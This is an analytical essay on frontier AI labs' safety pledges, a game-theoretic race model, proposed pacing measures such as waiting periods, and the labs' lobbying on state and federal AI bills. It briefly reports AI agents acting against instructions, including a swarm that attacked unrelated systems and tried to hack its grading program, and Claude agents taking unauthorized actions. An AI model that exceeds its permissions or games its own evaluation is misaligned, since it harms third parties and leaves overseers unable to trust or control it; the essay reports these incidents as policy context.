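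*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing of 10 November that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had calculated from Anthropic's private August figures that progress was already 1.97 times the baseline. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not met the threshold by mid-July. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

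People at the company had understood the old policy to require Anthropic to pause at a comparable threshold unless it had security against state-backed hackers. Under version 3.4, it plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and report on the results. These measures are useful, but Anthropic can do all of them while training the next model at full speed. The filing also gives some support to Karnofsky's point about honesty, because Anthropic seems unlikely to have announced this so readily if the announcement had obliged it to pause.

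On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also put off a training run. Karnofsky had said that dropping the commitment left the company free to pause when a pause made sense, and this is the kind of pause he meant. But Anthropic also decides how long the slowdown lasts and what would end it. In his November essay, Amodei describes these measures as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", so they are not yet promises. Mowshowitz wrote in April that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost, he would publicly admit to having misjudged it. A delay of weeks is probably too short to meet that condition.

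### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2023 OpenAI made its best-known safety pledge, promising a new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Less than a year later both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and never came close to providing the 20%.

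OpenAI could argue that it still had until 2027. It had set no interim timetable and published no figures, so nobody outside could show that it was behind. The pledge covered 20% of the computing power the company owned in 2023, so even if OpenAI had kept it, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company grew. If its computing power grew tenfold, the team would have had 2% of the total.

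In April 2025, OpenAI added its own exception to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks really have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. For the most dangerous category of model, the framework still required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, which is firmer than anything in Anthropic's policy since February 2026.

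Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, too, said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. By the spring of 2025, all three labs had made their promises conditional on their rivals' behaviour. Each clause is sensible by itself, but together they make the promises fragile. For illustration, if five labs each had an independent 90% chance of keeping their safeguards for a year, the chance that all five would do so is only 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one lab lapses, which may give the rest grounds to lower their own safeguards.

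Google promised governments in 2023, and again at a summit in Seoul in 2024, that it would publish safety information about its major models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the usual safety document, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google explained that the release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its word. The delay was short, and nobody has shown that it caused harm. But these documents are meant to let outsiders judge a model before millions of people depend on it, and a company can postpone them whenever it likes if it is free to call any launch experimental.

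The pledge on weapons that Google dropped in February 2025 was much clearer. Hassabis's company had once made a ban on military use a condition of its sale to Google, so he had the best claim to hold Google to the original promise. By 2025 he ran Google's AI division and no longer wanted the promise kept. He co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. The post cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

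### What would make a promise binding

In nearly all these cases, the company that made the promise also interpreted it, judged whether it had been kept and could change it. Letting an outsider see the evidence removes part of that problem. Anthropic has let METR examine unredacted material, and METR (2026) concluded that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its finding on automated research. But Anthropic requires such a review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk, or if the Trust asks for one. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were right, and neither kind of reviewer can stop a release.

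For a promise to bind a lab, breaking it must also hurt the lab more than keeping it. So far the penalty has been embarrassment, which works for small promises but poorly for large ones. Anthropic would probably work hard to avoid admitting that it had missed a Roadmap goal. But a long pause could cost it billions in revenue, which would hurt it far more than any embarrassment. Nine months after it gave up the pause commitment, investors bought $81 billion of its shares.

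The law can penalise labs for breaking their safety promises, but current penalties are small. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The developer also writes the framework itself and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin criticised as weaker than the RSP. OpenAI faces a tougher obligation in one respect, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California can take it to court if it puts shareholders ahead of safety, and it can't remove that condition by revising a published policy.

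The law Amodei now proposes would still let Anthropic rewrite its own policy, but would also give the government a say in whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough for the company to continue.

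## Whether a careful lab at the frontier raises standards or speeds up the race

Without such a law, a careful lab can influence its rivals mainly by example, and it can't set an example at the frontier without competing there. Amodei concedes that leading the race makes the example stronger but also speeds up the field. The break-even example assumed a size for each of these effects, and a formal model of the race helps to show what the sizes depend on.

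### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is random and lies between 0 and *µ*. A large *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
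- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, while a disaster is worth nothing to anyone. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

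If two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1 are completely safe, and neither knows its own or the other's capability, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point. This adds about one point to its expected payoff, because the AI it would win with is almost certainly safe. The added danger subtracts only half a point, because the team's AI can cause a disaster only if the team wins, which happens half the time. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until *s* = 0.5, where winning is worth only half as much and a further cut would bring no net gain. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

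In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
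|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams instead of two | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, skill twice as important | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Enmity between teams always increases the danger. Adding teams usually does too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

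In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to cut corners. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures may therefore have a drawback, since competitors can use them to judge how close they are. The finding doesn't apply to publishing safety methods, because the model only covers knowledge of capability.

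The model leaves out most of what Anthropic says it contributes. In the model, all teams are equally hostile and equally afraid of disaster, each chooses its safety level once, and none can teach another a safer method or persuade a government to act. A careful newcomer is therefore just one more team, and in the example it raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%.

### Adding a careful team

Some of the missing pieces are easy to add to the case in which nobody knows any capability. The variations below are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

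Suppose a third team enters and publicly commits to a safety level of 0.8, whatever the others do. The two original teams then settle at about 0.45. The careful team wins only 9% of the time, and the overall risk is 51%. That is much lower than the 67% risk with an ordinary third team, but no lower than if the careful team had stayed out.

Suppose instead that there is no third team, and one of the original two makes the same commitment. Its rival raises its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.69, because it is now more likely to win and has more to lose from a disaster. The risk falls to 27%. One team's caution can therefore make a rival more careful even if the rival has no interest in copying it, but the commitment does far more good when it comes from a team already in the race. On these numbers, Anthropic's founders had little reason to enter in 2021, but Anthropic in 2026 has a strong reason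 to be more careful than its competitors. This result holds only if the rival believes the commitment and fears disaster.

The race to the top is also supposed to spread safety techniques. If three ordinary teams shared methods that reduced the slowdown from precautions by a third, their risk would fall from 67% back to 50%. A law that held all three to a minimum safety level of 0.8 would cut the risk to 20% without changing any team's chance of winning.

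### What rivals have copied

The best-known evidence for the race to the top is that eleven other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. OpenAI's first version came three months later, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's in May 2024. Both are structured much like Anthropic's. But *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on the company's business and its founding ideas, points out that the labs may have developed similar policies in parallel, under similar regulatory pressure.

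The dates don't rule that out. The British government asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments in Seoul that they would publish frameworks. The labs also share an adviser, METR, which has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic's example probably made it easier for others to follow, but it is impossible to know how many of the eleven would have written a framework without it.

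Biology filters present the same difficulty. Anthropic switched on its stricter protections in May 2025, and in July OpenAI did something similar for its ChatGPT agent, also as a precaution. But OpenAI had said in February that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, so it would probably have done so anyway.

Laws are better evidence that the frameworks mattered. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, and the European Union's 2025 code of practice sets the same expectation for companies with the most capable models. Legislators could more easily require something that several companies had shown to be workable. However, if a company publishes a framework because the law requires it, that isn't evidence that the company followed Anthropic's example.

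Amodei's evidence, from conversations he has seen but outsiders haven't, is that rivals become interested in a practice once recruits cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that it can mislead rivals, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think the company wants to hear about. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about that practice.

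In August 2026, OpenAI set the example by pausing some work on its upcoming Astra model because of possible critical cybersecurity risks, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped training in some environments, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its normal work.

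OpenAI's example may have contributed very little to this apparent race to the top. Both companies had just had serious incidents in which their agents acted against instructions in the real world, and Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the change to an open letter from lab employees in the same few weeks. If OpenAI's example did contribute, then rivals can raise Anthropic's standards, and the benefit doesn't depend on Anthropic being in front.

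### Signs that Anthropic has sped up the field

Rivals also copy products. Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets its model write and run software, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google in June. Someone would surely have built such tools without Anthropic, but competitors learned from its success what customers would pay for. Coding tools affect the pace of AI more than most products do, because the labs use them to build their next models.

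Revenue has grown quickly too. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises. For example, if a company growing tenfold has 20% of the revenue and the rest grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.8-fold, compared with 7.4-fold if the company has 60%.

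More revenue pays for more computing, which makes stronger models possible. But some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI or Google, and investors might have given those companies more money. Anthropic's revenue growth is therefore the most it could have added to the industry's revenue, not counting any spending it provokes from competitors.

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff at the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and METR tentatively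 guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

The doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main measurement at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are.

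These results show that Anthropic has sped itself up, but not necessarily that it has sped up the field. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures for its own models also show a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. Perhaps each company would have reached this point at about the same time without the other.

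Anthropic tries not to give its methods away. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders must take much of METR's conclusion on trust. And competitors can respond to a better product without knowing how Anthropic made it.

Neither side can prove its case, because neither can observe an industry without Anthropic. The evidence does suggest that Anthropic's example is less necessary than it was, and that its effect on the pace of AI development is probably greater. When Anthropic published its framework, it was a small company with little revenue and could hardly have been driving the race. By 2026 it was leading, and governments had begun to require frameworks.

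### The promise not to push the frontier

A lab that stayed slightly behind the frontier could study strong models without setting the pace. Samin says Amodei led early investors and recruits to expect this approach. The complaint is easier to judge if we separate three ways of pushing the frontier: training a stronger model than anyone else's, publishing how to do it, and releasing the model to customers.

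The written record is clearest on Anthropic's policy for publishing and releasing its work. The company trained its first Claude in 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of selling it. In March 2023 it said it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also wrote that it generally didn't publish its capabilities work, to avoid speeding up progress. The company described these practices but did not promise to continue them.

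The idea that Anthropic would never train the strongest model has much less support. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, the company proposed a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day. It also predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead to catch. An investor who read this could hardly have expected Anthropic to stay behind in training, but could still have believed that it would hold back its releases. Amodei may have gone further in private than either document does.

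While Anthropic held Claude back from release, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Google rushed to answer it. One small company's caution did not prevent the rush, but it did mean that Anthropic had not started it, which is roughly what a policy of not pushing the frontier can achieve.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that all the leading companies slow down together, so that none would have to choose between leading the race and falling behind. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much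 of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Altman and Musk both responded favourably within days, as Karpf notes, and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A coordinated slowdown would bind them only if everyone else joined, so they gave up nothing by supporting it.

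In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists its five principles, which work as follows:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or outside bodies that they license would test the models.
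- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- For perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, a much more capable new model could not help to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen this wait.
- The government could block a model whose capabilities had outrun its safety and security.

States could go further in most areas. The waiting period targets full recursive self-improvement, in which each model would build its successor without people taking part or understanding what was happening.

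Anthropic also voluntarily delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this would give the company time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

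Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Neither could check, but embedded evaluators could answer this kind of question if Anthropic let them publish what they found.

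### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, which wants superintelligence delayed to 2040, has estimated the effects using a computer model of "takeoff", the period in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. Its researchers compare when AI reaches certain abilities with and without a given measure, across a wide range of assumptions, and report the median. According to Lifland, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the delay's length.

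The effect is so small because the estimate assumes that other research and development continues. Anthropic's staff can still run experiments and improve existing models, then apply what they learn when the postponed training begins. Lifland thinks the estimated delay is slightly too short.

Waiting periods do more because they repeat with every new model and slow the process by which AI improves AI. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same takeoff model to see when superintelligence would arrive. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose limiting the share of its computing that a company may spend on capabilities research.

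| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| The same | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
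| 15% limit on computing for capabilities research | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

The rows measure different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable. The waiting-period estimates are also not independent, since they all come from one group's model. Lifland's figure for the 60–90-day wait generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock explain that even this wait gains only a few months because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

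Amodei hopes for far more, and wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Of the measures in the table, only the limit on research computing comes near that, and Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine the limit with a deployment lag, because the limit slows research immediately and the lag has lasting effects.

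The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. In September he compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) raised the reduced speed from 50 to 85. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter if research continued during the waits.

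These criticisms are right that the voluntary steps gain little time, but the steps could have other benefits. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the next model will be safer even if it arrives only three days later. The 14-day wait also gives the industry practice with a rule that Congress might later extend. None of the estimates includes any effect on other companies. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the same wait, Anthropic's example would have had a larger effect than its own delay.

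OpenAI has so far answered with a different proposal from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He suggests common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross these limits until they reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen and colleagues would welcome this but prefer other measures, partly because a company could game the score. A model trained never to use the letter Z could predict ordinary text badly and still be extremely capable. Even so, two leading rivals are now publicly proposing ways to slow down, which neither was doing a year earlier.

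Any American slowdown also gives Chinese developers time to catch up. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the lead in computing power matters more, and that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much as China. Lifland agrees that the United States should slow down, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead, and so would require an agreement with China.

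### Who should set the pace

Karpf's objection to the September essay would apply even to a much longer delay, because he doesn't think AI companies should decide how fast to go. He believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. In Karpf's view, all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which will revise any that get in its way. He would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

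Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that the supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at an AI company would work beside people earning several times as much and might soon apply for one of their jobs. If the industry paid evaluators enough to prevent that, they would depend on the industry for their income. He thinks evaluators would more likely resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

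METR's autumn assessment partly answers him and partly confirms his point. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and it published a conclusion that many people found alarming. It could also say that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, but it could not publish that evidence.

Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In September, Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and the November outline would let officials block models and lengthen the waiting period. Anthropic would still have helped design the rules, but it could not change them alone, whereas it can now end its 14-day experiment at any time.

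## Whose interests the labs' lobbying serves

Anthropic and its rivals had been helping to shape AI law for two years before Anthropic called for a slower pace. Their letters, endorsements, donations and, since October 2026, a leaked bill are easier to judge than their motives.

### A test for regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. One way is to ask for a rule that keeps competitors out, which is what Sacks says Anthropic is doing. Another is to weaken a rule that would have restrained the company, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls "corrosive capture" and which safety advocates say Anthropic is doing. Four questions help to tell them apart:

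- Who bears the cost of the rule?
- Does it exempt small firms?
- Does it bind the company that supports it, by requiring something the company wasn't already doing?
- Did the company ask for more or less than lawmakers were offering?

A company that wants to keep out competitors will support rules that cost them more than they cost it, and may ask for stricter ones. If it wants to avoid regulation, it will ask for weaker rules than lawmakers propose. A company that asks for stricter rules and pays much of the cost doesn't fit either accusation.

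### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them before any disaster happened.

In July Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill only if they changed it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to rely mainly on liability after a catastrophe rather than enforcement beforehand. Legislators made several of these changes in August. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed even the amended bill, arguing that such rules were a matter for Congress and that the bill would drive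 talent out of California. Google also objected. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

People still disagree about what Anthropic did. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that the company publicly opposed the bill and later endorsed a far weaker one. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei says his part was working on a substitute. Lansing's account roughly fits July but leaves out August, when Anthropic came closer to supporting the bill than either of its main rivals did.

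The bill would have cost the largest developers, including Anthropic, the most. Few start-ups could spend $100 million on training one model, so the bill was a poor barrier to small competitors. Anthropic also asked for a weaker bill than Wiener proposed, which fits the charge that it was weakening safety law. Anthropic could say that it was trying to make the bill workable and easier to pass, but Newsom vetoed it anyway.

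### The moratorium and SB 53

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that this was "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. OpenAI, by contrast, had asked the White House in March to shield AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Google had also asked for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The Senate removed the provision from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

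Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, even though it would have freed the company from rules without its having to give anything up. That opposition is not well explained by the charge that labs lobby to avoid rules, or by the charge that they lobby to burden start-ups. A company hoping to burden start-ups might prefer state laws to none, but the state laws under discussion mostly spared start-ups.

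California tried again with SB 53. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener presented the bill as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. The law's main duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Most start-ups never train a model large enough for the law to cover.

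Anthropic endorsed California's AI safety bill in September 2025, shortly after legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to European or federal arrangements. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions.

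Amodei has said that Anthropic wanted a stronger version of the California bill. Outsiders can't check what the company asked for in private, but its later conduct partly supports his claim. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed an Illinois law requiring third-party safety audits before it passed in May 2026. If Anthropic had been behind the removal of audits from the California bill, its endorsement of them in Illinois a few months later would be odd.

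SB 53 did bind Anthropic, but it required little change because the company already published a framework. The law was a greater burden on large competitors that had been less thorough, which gave Anthropic a small advantage over them but none over the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the bill had problems and that large fines for technical violations were a real risk to smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, its sponsor in the state senate, replied that the bill didn't apply to small companies.

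Clark's objection does not fit either theory about Anthropic well. He was defending small firms, which would be strange if he wanted to crush them, but the bill already excluded them. In effect, he criticised the strongest state law then proposed, although Anthropic never formally opposed it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result. The wider industry had pressed for the changes, so Anthropic deserves only part of the blame for them.

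The leading labs don't always lobby together, even on bills that would affect them all in the same way. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that they disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. This suggests that the labs aren't acting as a cartel to write their own rules, since a cartel would presumably have agreed on a position beforehand.

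### Chip export controls

Amodei has campaigned since at least January 2025 for stricter limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic asked the Trump administration to tighten the rules it had inherited from the Biden administration, and Amodei objected publicly when President Trump allowed some sales again. OpenAI has supported controls less insistently.

Of all the policies Anthropic has supported, export controls best fit the charge of regulatory capture. Nvidia loses sales and Chinese developers lose computing power, while Anthropic loses almost nothing, since it already refuses to sell to companies based in China. It may even gain, because American labs can buy the chips that Nvidia cannot ship to China. Anthropic also asked for stricter controls than the government was proposing.

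One reason for the policy unrelated to Anthropic's profits is that a larger American lead would make it safer for American companies to slow down. People with no shares in an AI company also support the controls, for military reasons. The policy would therefore be defensible even if Anthropic benefited from it, but the benefit is a good reason not to rely on Anthropic's estimate of how much the controls achieve.

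In the summer of 2026 the government used a similar power against Anthropic, imposing export controls that shut down two of the company's most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a whirlwind of phone calls between officials and executives beforehand. Zimmermann's newspaper, the *Washington Examiner*, reported that the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had added safeguards. Anthropic's next proposal to Congress would have made such an order much harder to issue.

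### Money in the midterms

AI companies and their backers also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. By late September the top AI companies had spent at least $55.7 million, according to a *New York Times* count cited by Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*. The sums that people pledged or raised were larger:

| Donor or group | Amount | What the money was for |
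|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, backed by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman | $125 million raised by early 2026, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife | Candidates who want one light federal standard instead of state laws |
| Meta | About $65 million planned | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | $20 million announced in February 2026, to Public First Action | Candidates who support AI safeguards and export controls |

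Brockman gave his money as an individual, but he is OpenAI's president. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly and was running for Congress.

Anthropic's $20 million donation was real support for regulation, against a much richer opponent. It was a small financial sacrifice, since the company earned that much about every five and a half hours in the first half of 2026. The political risk was larger. Lansing quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company warns investors that its political engagement could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". In the same filing, the company says the rules it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors.

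When Anthropic announced the donation, it said Congress should not override state laws without replacing them with stronger safeguards. Eight months later, its own bill was public, and people who had taken this statement as its position could compare the two.

### The bill that leaked

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, frontier labs would have to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. They would also have to let independent evaluators examine them and their models. A lab could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

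An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. If Commerce then wanted to block the model, it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that:

- the risk was foreseeable and imminent
- it involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control

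Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting at frontier labs. The laws Hashim lists are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law. Anthropic had endorsed two of these and welcomed the third. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft left laws on child safety and civil rights alone but would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

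Congress already had a stronger bill than Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought an early draft of the act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But the FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators who certify themselves to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

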